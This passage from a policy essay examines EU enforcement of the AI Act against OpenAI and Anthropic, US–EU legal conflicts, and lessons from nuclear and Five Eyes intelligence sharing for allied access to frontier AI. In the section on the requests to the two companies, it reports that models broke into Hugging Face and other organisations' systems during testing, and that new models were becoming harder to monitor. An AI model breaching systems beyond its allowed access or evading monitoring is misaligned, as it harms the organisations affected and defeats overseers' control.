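On 10 September Regnier announced that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) adds that the agency already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) points out that ENISA got Mythos 5 three months after Anthropic's selected partners did. By then Anthropic had released the next version, Mythos 5.1, to American organisations.

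Anthropic granted access less than six weeks after the new powers took effect, which suggests that they helped. But Regnier credited "constructive engagement" and did not mention a legal order, and ENISA does not conduct evaluations under Article 92. The American government, which had a say in which partners received Mythos 5, may also have caused part of the delay.

The access is more useful against monopoly than against misuse, because ENISA can use the model to find flaws in European software and warn the maintainers.

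### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August, when it sent model developers formal requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. The Office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

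OpenAI and Anthropic then faced further questions about two incidents. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's had gained access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before they became public, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. They also volunteered documents.

The AI Office considered those documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). AISI could only have asked the companies again. In November the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk's newsletter, the Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, days before AISI published its own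 warning on the subject.

#### Whether the Act covers an escape during testing

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work. Bot Mutiny's summary of the interview, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), quotes him as calling it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that a company has put into service.

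An unnamed Commission official agreed that the AI Office would not police the testing of models. But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, and the break-in affected some of them. The Commission compares the escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

Scannell seems to have the better reading of Article 2(8). The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models does not seem to fit that definition, because nobody intended the models to do it.

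The Commission may do better with Article 55, which requires developers to assess the risks of developing a model as well as selling it. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission would still have to show that the duty already applied to the models involved.

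The timing of the incidents may also help the companies. Both happened before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to fine developers, and European law does not normally allow retroactive penalties. The Commission could still fine either company for giving a misleading answer to its questions, whatever a court decided about the incidents.

Even the duty to report incidents has gaps. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in but that future incidents may not be reportable. The Act's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, such as a death, a major disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property. A model's escape might not meet that definition if the model was caught before it caused harm, even though the escape would be a valuable warning.

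#### The outcome so far

Both companies have replied. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg in early December that the Commission was still assessing the answers and had "only sent requests for information". Bloomberg's sources expect formal proceedings to open in December or January. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

In September, Regnier had said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). It has not come close to doing so. But two American companies have answered detailed questions from a foreign regulator that can fine them if they mislead it. Britain's arrangements do not have that effect.

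### The transatlantic dispute

American officials have long complained that European technology rules fall mainly on American companies. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology firms. Ten days later, President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign taxes and regulations that he considered unfair to those firms. That August he also threatened to restrict chip exports to countries with such rules. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative warned that European service companies, such as the French AI developer Mistral, could face fees and restrictions.

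These threats were mostly about digital taxes, competition law and rules for online platforms. The United States could use the same measures over the AI Act. The threat to restrict chip exports would be especially serious, because Europe needs American chips to run its own AI.

The complaint has some basis. Most frontier developers are American, so even a rule that treats every company alike will fall mostly on American ones. A large fine would move money from an American company to European public budgets. The Commission also has industrial ambitions, and an American official might reasonably wonder whether it would use the source code it demands to further them. The confidentiality duty in Article 78 is meant to prevent that, but American officials would have to trust the Commission to obey it.

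The Commission answers that it is protecting its own public. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told reporters that advanced AI can produce a working cyberattack in minutes or hours, and that such attacks "can endanger our infrastructure and society". Her argument, set out in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen*, applies to models from any country. The August requests also went to companies in Europe and Asia, which makes it harder to argue that the Commission was singling out American companies. European companies that sell in the United States likewise have to obey American regulators.

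But this answer works best when a model causes harm in Europe. It gives the EU a much weaker claim to know how the American government uses a model on Americans.

### When American law forbids what European law demands

A developer could one day be unable to obey both the United States and the European Union. The American measures of 2026 differ considerably in how much they would excuse its failure to comply in Europe.

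If the White House informally asked Anthropic to keep a model from the AI Office, as it asked developers to keep new models from AISI, Anthropic would still have to give the Commission whatever the Act requires. It could tell the White House that complying might cost it 3% of its worldwide sales. Unlike a voluntary agreement with Britain, a legal duty therefore gives a developer that is reluctant to go along with its own government a reason to refuse.

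An export licence requirement like the one imposed in June would create a real conflict between US and EU law. If the Commission ordered a developer to provide a model while the US Commerce Department forbade it to give any foreign national access, the developer would almost certainly obey the Commerce Department. A person who wilfully breaches US export law can be imprisoned for up to 20 years, while under the AI Act the company would face a fine.

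Companies have had to choose between American and European law before. A 1996 European law forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions, including some on Iran. When the United States restored its Iran sanctions in 2018, large European companies such as the oil company Total left Iran anyway to protect their American business. An American AI developer has even more to lose by defying the American government.

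The seriousness of the conflict would depend on what the Commission wanted.

| What the Commission demands | Possible American obstacle | A possible way round |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own test results and incident reports | Usually none | Hand them over, with any controlled technical details removed |
| Use of a hosted model | An export licence requirement, if a court accepts that use is an export | Apply for a licence |
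| Weights or source code | Export controls, on firmer legal ground | Let an American expert inspect them in the United States |
| Results of classified American tests | Secrecy law | Ask the American government |

The Commission can appoint outsiders to evaluate models on its behalf, so using an American expert might work. An American who tested the model in the United States would not be a foreign national receiving it. The expert could then send the Commission a report that described the model's capabilities but left out technical details. But the Commission would have to trust someone whom the American government could prosecute for revealing too much.

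If no compromise were possible, the Commission would have to decide whether to punish the developer for obeying American law. The AI Act contains no automatic defence for this, but fines must be proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce or cancel them. The US Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958). A lower court had thrown out a company's case because it had not produced bank records that Swiss law forbade it to disclose. The Supreme Court reversed the decision because the company had tried in good faith to comply. European judges do not have to follow that ruling, but they might well be similarly lenient towards a developer that had applied for a licence and been refused.

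The developer could also stop offering the model in the EU. This would not excuse earlier breaches, but the Commission would lose most of its power to ask about later versions. European hospitals and companies would also lose the model, just as they would if the United States had cut them off. A recall ordered by the Commission would have the same effect, so the Commission has good reason to avoid this, its heaviest penalty, and a developer that knows this may take the threat less seriously. But in either case the developer would lose its European customers, so it would prefer to answer questions as long as its own government lets it.

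## What nuclear and intelligence sharing between allies shows

Allies have to bargain for American secrets because no one can fine the American government for withholding information, as the European Commission can fine a company. Britain has bargained with the United States over nuclear weapons since the Second World War. Its experience and the exchange of intelligence among five English-speaking countries provide more than 80 years of evidence on whether sharing between allies lasts and whether it restrains the stronger partner.

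### The wartime consent rule

Britain began serious work on an atomic bomb before the United States did, but only the Americans could afford the factories. On 19 August 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), which pooled the two efforts. Each country promised never to use the bomb against the other, not to use it against anyone else without the other's consent, and not to tell third parties about the work unless both agreed. Britain also gave up any commercial benefits beyond what the president considered fair.

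A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian oversaw the project. Its members and their immediate advisers could share all information with each other, while scientists could share information with people working on the same part of the research. The committee would decide case by case how to share information about the design and operation of large plants. Those plants made the explosive material, so Britain had no guaranteed access to the knowledge it would most need to build a bomb alone.

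The United States asked for Britain's consent only once before using the bomb. The US State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945) record that on 4 July 1945 Field Marshal Wilson told the committee that the British government agreed to the use of the weapon against Japan, and the committee took note. Britain had therefore approved the bomb's use 12 days before it was first tested.

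*No Annihilation Without Representation*, a history of nuclear decision-making in the NATO alliance, says it is debatable whether a British objection would have changed the American decision. By then the United States had the material, the bombers and the crews, and Britain had nothing left to withhold. The two governments also wanted the same thing, so the episode is poor evidence that a consent rule can restrain a government.

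### The McMahon Act and the loss of the consent rule

In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries decided to end it. In November 1945 their successors, Truman and Attlee, signed a memorandum with the Canadian prime minister calling for "full and effective cooperation". *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, an internal State Department history by Arneson, describes how Truman and Attlee then disagreed about what that phrase meant. Attlee expected help with building reactors to make plutonium. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed.

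The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act, barred the United States from sharing nuclear secrets with any other country. Late changes to the bill added heavy punishments for passing on secrets, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Congress did not learn of the Quebec Agreement until 1947 (International Churchill Society, 2013), so most of the legislators who voted for the act could not have known that it broke a promise to Britain.

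Senators Vandenberg and Hickenlooper were unhappy to learn that a foreign government could veto American use of the atomic bomb, and they met with the State Department in November 1947. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* records Vandenberg saying that he would propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain, which badly needed it, if the department failed to end the veto and get better terms on uranium.

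Britain had uranium to bargain with. It was receiving half of the new ore and had stockpiled about 3,200 tons, while the American programme was running short. Its negotiators arrived under orders not to ship any of the stockpile, but they went home midway through the talks to consult and returned ready to give up most of it. Lovett described the result to a congressional committee in January 1948 (*Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*). The United States would get all the Belgian Congo's uranium for two years, and the consent rule was dropped. In exchange, Britain got cooperation in nine areas of research, as far as American law allowed, though Lovett told the committee, "We stand to learn more than we give."

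The governments kept a weaker version of the rule about third parties. *Letter from Roger Makins to Lewis L. Strauss* (Makins, 1954) quotes a clause requiring each government to consult its partners before disclosing classified atomic information to other countries. The new arrangement therefore still restricted Britain's sharing of this information, but it no longer limited when the United States could use the bomb.

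Attlee tried to recover some of this in December 1950, fearing that the United States might use the bomb in the Korean War. Truman told him he would not consider using it without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing. *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)* (1950) reports that Truman refused, saying that if a man's word was no good, "it wasn't made any better by writing it down". The public statement the next day promised only to keep Britain informed.

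American officials then asked the British to delete Truman's promise from their minutes of the meeting. The British removed it from the copy they exchanged with the Americans but left it in their own files. According to Jones (2011), in *Great Britain, the United States, and Consultation*, the British kept pressing for a formal agreement until 1954, and the Americans remained determined to make the decision alone.

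Truman did not use the bomb in Korea. Attlee's visit may have helped, but the American position paper for the talks already stressed a desire not to use it. The same paper recommended against any commitment that would restrict American action.

### Britain's own bomb and the agreement of 1958

Britain tested its first atomic bomb in Australia on 3 October 1952, which the UK Defence Journal presents as proof that Britain was willing to master the technology alone. Britain then tested hydrogen bombs in 1957. That October, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. President Eisenhower already thought the McMahon Act had been a mistake, and Sputnik gave him a much better argument for changing it.

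Congress amended the law on 2 July 1958, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the next day. The law still in force, printed in govinfo's *Access to Restricted Data*, sets three main conditions for sharing weapon designs:

- the ally must already have made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons
- it must be contributing substantially to the common defence
- the president must find that sharing will help American security without unreasonable risk

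At the time only Britain could meet the first condition. Congress had stopped nuclear sharing with Britain when Britain had no bomb, and allowed it again after Britain had shown it could build one without help.

Other allies could get less sensitive information, such as what they needed to train their forces, plan their defences or judge what an enemy's weapons could do. The law therefore distinguishes information about what a weapon can do from information about how to make it. This is similar to the difference between a report on an AI model's capabilities and a description of how it was trained.

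Britain also had knowledge to offer the United States. When the two countries' weapon scientists met later in 1958, the Americans called a recess after hearing about British designs, according to a member of the British team. They apparently had not expected the British to know so much.

The 1958 agreement did not restore the consent rule, but Britain got a narrower version that June in a separate deal, the Murphy–Dean Agreement. It set out how the two governments would consult before using American nuclear forces based in Britain, or British forces carrying American warheads (Jones, 2024, *A matter of joint decision*). The prime minister told Parliament in 1960 that any emergency use of the American bases was a matter for joint decision (Hansard, 1960). Britain therefore had a say over weapons on its soil, but the president alone could authorize the use of American weapons elsewhere, such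 as those on submarines in the Pacific.

Sharing may even have been meant to reduce restraint on using atomic weapons. An American policy paper from the early 1950s, published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954*, lists the reasons for telling allies more about these weapons. One was to inspire them to act with the United States in a crisis, giving it "greater freedom of action" to use the weapons. An ally that has helped with the planning may find it harder to object later.

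The agreement has lasted 68 years, but the amount of help has varied. *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024) quotes a 1987 British memo on how easily the United States could withdraw that help. Between 1963 and 1971, when Britain had stopped testing, the Americans "withdrew support from all but basic technology matters". The memo concluded that the exchange depended heavily on how credible the Americans judged Britain to be. The agreement stayed in force throughout, so an ally may receive very little information even when a sharing agreement is in place.

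Until recently the two governments also had to renew part of the agreement every ten years. IPFM's *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) reports that they removed the end date for transfers of nuclear material and equipment in July 2024. The change took effect that November, and *USA* (Pollard, 2025), a defence minister's written answer to Parliament, describes the agreement as now "enduring in its entirety". Malcolm Chalmers, quoted in RUSI's *US and UK plan indefinite extension of nuclear weapons co-operation pact* (2024), welcomed the fact that no future administration could use a renewal as leverage. A future administration could still slow the flow of information, as the Americans did in the 1960s.

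### Consultation without a veto in NATO

Except for France, which tested its first bomb in 1960, NATO's other members had no nuclear weapons of their own to bargain with, but many expected a nuclear war to be fought on their territory. In 1954, after the American secretary of state spoke of retaliating instantly by means "of our own choosing", the Canadian foreign minister, Lester Pearson, suggested the slogan "No annihilation without consultation".

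But not all the allies wanted a veto. *No Annihilation Without Representation* describes West German officials who feared that "several fingers on the 'safety catch'" would make the threat of retaliation less believable. Some in the Danish government worried that if voters knew Denmark had a say, they would demand that it refuse. The Americans would not let any other member of the 15-country alliance block them.

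In May 1962 NATO adopted guidelines that linked consultation to the time available. The allies expected very little chance to consult after a Soviet nuclear attack. They expected to consult after a large conventional attack, and agreed that they must do so before any nuclear use in a smaller or more ambiguous conflict. Washington also agreed that year to consult the allies on using nuclear weapons anywhere in the world "if time permitted". The United States barely consulted them during the Cuban Missile Crisis that October.

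Several schemes for shared control also failed. The strategist Klaus Knorr proposed letting five members decide by majority vote in wartime, which would have allowed three countries without nuclear weapons to outvote the United States and Britain. By the mid-1960s the alliance had given up on a jointly owned nuclear force, and in December 1966 it created the Nuclear Planning Group, where defence ministers discuss nuclear policy.

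NATO's Nuclear Planning Group has lasted 60 years. It began with four permanent and three rotating members, and since 1979 it has included every ally except France, which chooses to stay out. According to NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group (NPG)*, members decide by consensus and maintain political control of "all aspects" of the alliance's nuclear deterrence. But *No Annihilation Without Representation* finds that during the Cold War the group's job was to plan in peacetime, and that it would have had no substantive role in a wartime decision to use nuclear weapons.

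Peacetime planning still gave the allies some influence. In 1969 the group agreed guidelines on the first use of short-range nuclear weapons, based on a draft by the British and West German defence ministers. An American president could have ignored the guidelines in a war, but officers would have trained and planned with them in mind.

Countries with American weapons on their soil got more say over their use. Italy won the right to authorise the use of those based there, after American officials had tried to get it to accept vague wording instead. In the 1980s, American cruise missiles in Europe were supposed to leave their bases before firing, which required help from the local authorities. A US Senate report called this an "effective potential veto". Britain considered asking for a second key to the missiles but decided that this would suggest it had lost confidence in the Americans.

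A similar group for AI could discuss how the host state plans to use its models, which allies cannot find out by testing a commercial model. For example, allies might learn that the American military intended to let AI agents choose targets in a crisis, and could object months beforehand. But they would see only the plans that the United States chose to share.

### The UKUSA agreement and the Five Eyes

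Britain and the United States continued to share intelligence after their nuclear sharing collapsed in 1946. On 5 March that year, five months before the McMahon Act, British and American intelligence officials signed the secret agreement now called UKUSA. Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined over the next decade, and the group became known as the Five Eyes.

UKUSA covers signals intelligence, mainly intercepted foreign communications. Under the original text, the parties were to exchange everything from raw intercepts to broken codes and translations. Sharing was the default, and a party that wanted to withhold something was supposed to get the other's agreement. Neither party could deal with outside countries on signals intelligence without telling the other and, in most cases, getting its consent.

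A separate British and American statement on military information, published by the US State Department, had a wider escape clause. It promised a "full and frank interchange", but either government could exclude "newly-developed fields or projects" by notifying the other. Under such a clause, the United States could withhold information on frontier AI as a newly developed field.

UKUSA was not a treaty, and neither Congress nor Parliament voted on it. It has lasted because each member would lose a great deal by leaving. The members agreed to listen to different parts of the world, posted staff to one another's agencies and built stations on one another's territory. Britain could offer sites across its empire that the United States did not have. The agencies came to depend on one another's equipment and methods, so a complete break would damage the American agency as well as the British one.

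But the agreement doesn't let any member veto what another does with the intelligence, and the sharing has sometimes helped members get around limits on spying at home. When allies have objected, as Britain did over the boat strikes in 2025, they have withheld particular intelligence but continued the partnership.

### New Zealand and Ukraine

In 1984 New Zealand elected a Labour government that had promised to keep nuclear weapons out of the country. The United States would neither confirm nor deny whether its ships carried them, so in February 1985 New Zealand refused a visit by the destroyer USS Buchanan. The Americans responded by cancelling exercises and cutting off much of the intelligence they supplied. In August 1986 they suspended their security guarantee to New Zealand under the ANZUS treaty, their alliance with Australia and New Zealand.

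New Zealand refused to give in and wrote the ban into law in 1987, where it remains. The United States had also cut cooperation selectively. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency stayed in the Five Eyes and opened a new satellite interception station in 1989, which the other members could use. Full intelligence cooperation with the United States did not return until 2009.

Ukraine had much less time. President Trump quarrelled with President Zelensky at the White House on 28 February 2025 and suspended military aid on 3 March. Two days later the director of the CIA confirmed that the United States had also paused intelligence sharing. The satellite company Maxar then disclosed that the American government had suspended Ukraine's accounts on a programme that supplied Maxar's images. On 11 March Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States restored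 both the aid and the intelligence.

That same week, Russia recaptured much of the ground Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region. The Russian offensive had started before the pause, so it is hard to tell how much the loss of intelligence mattered.

The United States had paused aid as well as intelligence, and Ukraine had its own reasons to want a ceasefire, so the intelligence pause was only part of the pressure. Still, New Zealand was at peace and could wait for decades, while Ukraine needed nightly warnings of missile attacks. An ally's ability to resist therefore seems to depend on how quickly it would suffer without the information. A government that relied on an American model to defend its networks during a cyberattack would be closer to Ukraine's position.

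### What made sharing last

The most consistent advantage was having something to give in return. Uranium kept the Americans interested in Britain in the 1940s, and listening stations helped keep New Zealand in the Five Eyes. But Britain lost the consent rule despite its uranium, because it needed American aid more than the Americans needed British ore. The United States also paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine, even though Ukraine could offer battlefield intelligence on Russia.

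An independent capability mattered even more in the nuclear case. Congress reopened sharing in 1958 because Britain had one, and the Americans cut their help when they thought Britain's programme was declining. The capability also gave Britain a fallback if the United States stopped cooperating.

The McMahon Act, which Congress passed in 1946, overrode a secret promise between two leaders, and an amendment to the Act made the 1958 agreement possible. UKUSA has lasted without a law of its own, but it never faced a legal barrier like the McMahon Act.

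A common enemy helped in every lasting case of sharing, but was not enough by itself. Britain and the United States already shared a fear of the Soviet Union when Vandenberg threatened aid to Britain. The enemy's spies could also give allies a reason not to share. In early 1950 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb as part of the British team, confessed to passing secrets to the Soviet Union. His confession caused talks on closer cooperation to fail.

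These conditions explain why sharing lasted, but they don't show whether it restrained anyone. The United States accepted joint decisions about weapons on British soil and joint planning in NATO, but it removed the one rule that could have stopped it from using the bomb elsewhere. An ally that tries to use its access to AI information as a veto may therefore put that access at risk.

### Britain, the European Union and Japan

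No ally has all four advantages in AI.

| | Something to give | Independent capability | Protection in US law | Common rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Expert testing and intelligence | Strong in testing, weak in frontier models | None | China and Russia |
| European Union | A large market and ASML's chip-making machines | New legal powers and some developers behind the frontier | None | Russia, and China to a lesser extent |
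| Japan | Chip-making materials and equipment | A testing institute but no leading developer | None | China |

Britain comes closest to striking a bargain with the United States on AI like the one it has on nuclear weapons. AISI's testing is useful to American developers, which may be why the White House restored its access so quickly in October 2026. But the 1958 law rewarded progress in making weapons, and AISI's skill is in testing models that others make. If the United States applied the same standard to AI, Britain would fail it. The sovereign model that BAE Systems and others plan might help, but only if it came close enough to the frontier for Americans to learn from it.

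The EU's advantages are more useful for bargaining than for partnership. An American company will answer questions to keep its European customers, but the American government has no similar reason to give the Commission secret test results. The EU also has no intelligence service like Britain's, and its members disagree about how much of a threat China is.

Japanese suppliers of chip materials are hard to replace, and Japan's government is at least as worried about China as the American government is. In both respects Japan resembles Britain in the 1940s, when the scarce material was uranium. Japan also depends on American forces for its defence, so it might lose a confrontation over supplies, as Britain did in 1947.

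All three lack protection in American law. Congress could protect them with a rule like the 1958 one, but with expertise in testing as the entry requirement. Britain would qualify, and Japan and the EU would have a reason to build up their institutes. The rule would also need to let each ally see new models within a fixed time. Otherwise, the president could withhold information while keeping the agreement in force, as happened with nuclear weapons in the 1960s.

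### Where the comparison fails

Unlike the bomb project, which the American government owned, frontier models belong to private companies. This gives allies an option Attlee never had, since a British institute can deal with Anthropic or OpenAI directly. But the American government's promise to share information may not be enough, because a company that has made no promise of its own could still refuse.

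Nuclear knowledge also stays useful much longer than knowledge about frontier AI. A bomb design that Britain received in 1958 was still useful in the 1970s, so Britain could go eight years with little new information and remain a nuclear power. At the pace of Anthropic's recent releases, an ally that went eight years without new AI information would be dozens of versions behind. An AI agreement therefore has to deliver new information steadily, and the host state could stop the flow each time a new model is developed.

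Civilian use also changes the bargaining. Britain could sign away its commercial interest in atomic energy in 1943 because there was no civilian nuclear industry yet. Today, hospitals, banks and schools abroad already rely on American models, so cutting them off would do far more damage than cutting off a weapons laboratory. But unlike bomb factories, the American companies that supply these models would lose customers, which gives them a reason to lobby against a cut-off.

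Finally, software is easy to copy. In 1948 the United States could ask Britain to send back its uranium and weigh what arrived. If it asked an ally to delete a model's weights, it could never be sure that no copy remained, which gives it a strong reason not to share them. A rival that stole the weights could also start using them as soon as it had enough chips. By contrast, the Soviet Union had Fuchs's description of the plutonium bomb in 1945 but still needed four years, a reactor and tons of uranium to build one.

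## Whether sharing among allies replaces a monopoly with a club

The allies that shared nuclear and intelligence secrets also kept those secrets from everyone else. If the United States showed its frontier models to four friendly governments, a country such as Indonesia might then face five governments that hold the secret instead of one.

### The club objection

In June 2026 the G7 leaders discussed giving a limited number of "trusted partners" access to American frontier models (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*). G7 members could use the models to build stronger cyber defences against rivals such as China, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. A government given this access would be reluctant to quarrel with the United States, especially if it also relied on American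 forces for its defence. If it learned that American agencies were using a model to spy on Indonesian officials, it might ask for the results instead of objecting.

Members would also have reasons to keep the club small, since each new member might leak something and would shrink the advantage over outsiders. By July, only a few countries, including Britain, had been able to evaluate Anthropic's Mythos, while other European allies were still asking for access, according to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026).

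Outsiders could end up worse off than under an American monopoly. Today Indonesia can read what Britain's AISI publishes about American models. If Britain had to accept club secrecy in return for better access, Indonesia might lose that second opinion. The United States could also present its decisions as the agreed view of several democracies, which would make them harder to criticise.

International agreements on AI already leave most countries out. Clare and colleagues cite a UN count of membership in seven such agreements. Only the G7 countries had joined all seven, and 118 countries had joined none. Plans for allied projects tend to include a similar set of countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a frontier project led by the United States and names Britain, some European allies, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia as likely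 partners. It names no country in Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, defend a small core group because its work would include building dangerous systems to learn how to counter them, and because they consider the record of universal arms control discouraging. They propose wider groups around it for chip suppliers, testing institutes and scientists, and some of these groups would be open to China. The wider groups would receive much of what the core learned about safety but have no say over what it did.

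To outsiders, access under such arrangements can look revocable. *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), an essay in Pakistan's Express Tribune, compares the arrangements to the American offer of civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s, which Washington could withdraw from any country that displeased it. The essay treats the export order of June 2026 as proof that access to AI can be withdrawn just as easily.

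Excluded countries have other suppliers. The day after the report on the G7 talks, China's top diplomat invited all countries to join a global AI cooperation organisation (Stan, 2026, *China pitches free AI for the developing world*). By late July it had 29 founding members, and Xi Jinping had promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. According to *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (Dhanani, 2026), India and the Gulf states are also offering more AI technology abroad. This competition limits what a Western club could demand, but a country that switched to Chinese models would depend on a different host state with the same temptations.

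### Why a club might still be better than a monopoly

A government that abuses a secret capability needs everyone who knows about it to stay quiet, and a club increases the number of people who know. Suppose 1,000 Americans know of an abuse, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them exposes it that year is about 10%. If 5,000 people in five countries know, the chance rises to about 39%. Adding people also raises the chance of a leak that helps an enemy, so the members would try to limit how many people know.

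An American president also could not dismiss the foreigners among them. Zelikow and colleagues add that the best AI researchers come from many countries, and that enough of them must believe their work makes many countries safer. A project that served only one government might lose these researchers.

Elections help too, because the members hold them at different times. Australia and New Zealand vote roughly every three years or sooner, so each will normally hold an election during any four-year American presidential term. A new government has less reason to protect its predecessor's secrets and may want to expose them.

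A member government can expose only what its officials tell it. Lawfare's *Newly Disclosed NSA Documents Shed Further Light on Five Eyes Alliance* quotes David Lange, New Zealand's prime minister during the dispute over nuclear ships, who later wrote that he had had no idea how far his country was committed to an international electronic spying network. He called it an outrage that he and other ministers "were told so little". An AI club would need a rule requiring officials to brief each incoming government in full.

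### Three rules for a club of five

How much a club restrains its host state depends on what a dissenting member can do. Suppose the United States forms a club with four allies, and American agencies then misuse a model in a way the allies recognise as abuse. The United States will support its own conduct, so any restraint must come from the four allies.

If the host decides alone, the allies' objections have no formal effect. If a majority must object, three of the four allies have to do so. When each independently has a 30% chance of objecting, the chance that at least three do is 4 × 0.3³ × 0.7 + 0.3⁴, or about 8%. If any single member can block the use or publish the facts, one objection is enough, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%.

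| Chance that each ally objects | Host decides alone | Majority must object | Any member can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | Under 0.1% | 19% |
| 30% | 0% | 8% | 76% |
| 60% | 0% | 48% | 97% |

In these terms, the club objection is that shared interests push allies towards the top row, where a majority rule is hardly better than a monopoly. Letting any one member act alone would help, but the abuse would still go unchallenged about four times in five.

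Assuming that the allies decide independently also makes the any-member rule look better than it is. If the four allies always decided alike, both rules would give 30% in the middle row. It is therefore better for a club to have members that want different things from the United States than just to have many members.

A majority rule also has to specify how abstentions count. Britain avoided a public position on the boat strikes, and a nervous ally might similarly abstain. Suppose the United States and one ally support a use of AI, one ally objects and two abstain. The use goes ahead if the rules require three votes to stop it, but not if they require three votes to approve it. Requiring approval suits timid allies better, because they can withhold consent without openly opposing anyone.

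The right to publish would probably last longer than the right to block. A veto works only if the host obeys it, and the United States negotiated an end to Britain's veto over the atomic bomb as soon as Congress found out about it. But the host cannot take back a report that an ally has already published. It can still punish the ally by withholding the next model, so the allies would need to agree beforehand to share what they have with any member that loses access.

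Vetoes can also protect the host. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have a technical body maintain limits on AI development, but would let each member of an executive council veto the body's decisions. If the United States sat on that council, it could veto a ruling against itself. A club that wants to restrain its host should let any single member block dangerous uses of AI, but not findings about them.

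If any member can publish alone, one of them may publish something that should have stayed secret, such as an unrepaired flaw in hospital software. If each of the four allies has a 5% chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one does is 19%. If three of them must agree to publish, the chance of a mistaken publication falls to about 1 in 2,000. The club could use both rules, letting any member reveal that a government was using a model on its political opponents but requiring a majority to publish technical details that would help an attacker.

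### What allied surveillance shows

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the NSA, leaked documents showing how the Five Eyes treated one another's citizens.

#### Citizens of the members

Britain and the United States had an understanding that they would not spy on each other's people. If the NSA picked up a Briton's phone number while watching someone else, it was supposed to delete the number. *Documents show Blair government let US spy on Britons* (Channel 4 News, 2013) reports that Britain let the NSA keep and analyse landline numbers in 2004 and added mobile numbers, emails and internet records in 2007, including those of people who were not suspects.

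The understanding evidently had some force, since the NSA sought permission to relax it. But an NSA draft memo from 2005 shows that the agency was also considering acting without permission. A paragraph that British officials could read described targeting Britons with the full cooperation of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, while another that the Americans withheld from them provided for doing it "unilaterally". IBTimes UK's *UK Lets NSA Analyse and Store Phone Numbers of Innocent British Citizens* quotes the withheld text, which says each government had "reserved the right" to spy on the other's citizens when its own interests required it. Computerworld New Zealand's *Draft memo suggests US spying five eyes allies* reports that the proposed procedure covered all the Five Eyes countries, even where a partner had refused consent.

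It is unclear whether the NSA ever adopted the draft, and both governments declined to comment. Still, the draft suggests that a partner could refuse without being able to tell whether the Americans had respected the refusal. An AI club would have the same problem if members had to trust one another's word about how they used the models.

#### The host's own citizens

A club can make a government's own citizens less safe, because an agency barred from spying on them can ask a partner to do it. In the clearest case, Canada's intelligence service obtained warrants to intercept the communications of Canadians abroad after assuring a court that Canadian personnel would control the work from Canada. It then asked Five Eyes partners to help and did not tell the court. In 2013 a federal judge found that the service had deliberately withheld this from the court, and an appeal court upheld the main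 findings the next year. The partners did not expose the practice. The judge began asking questions after reading a Canadian watchdog's annual report.

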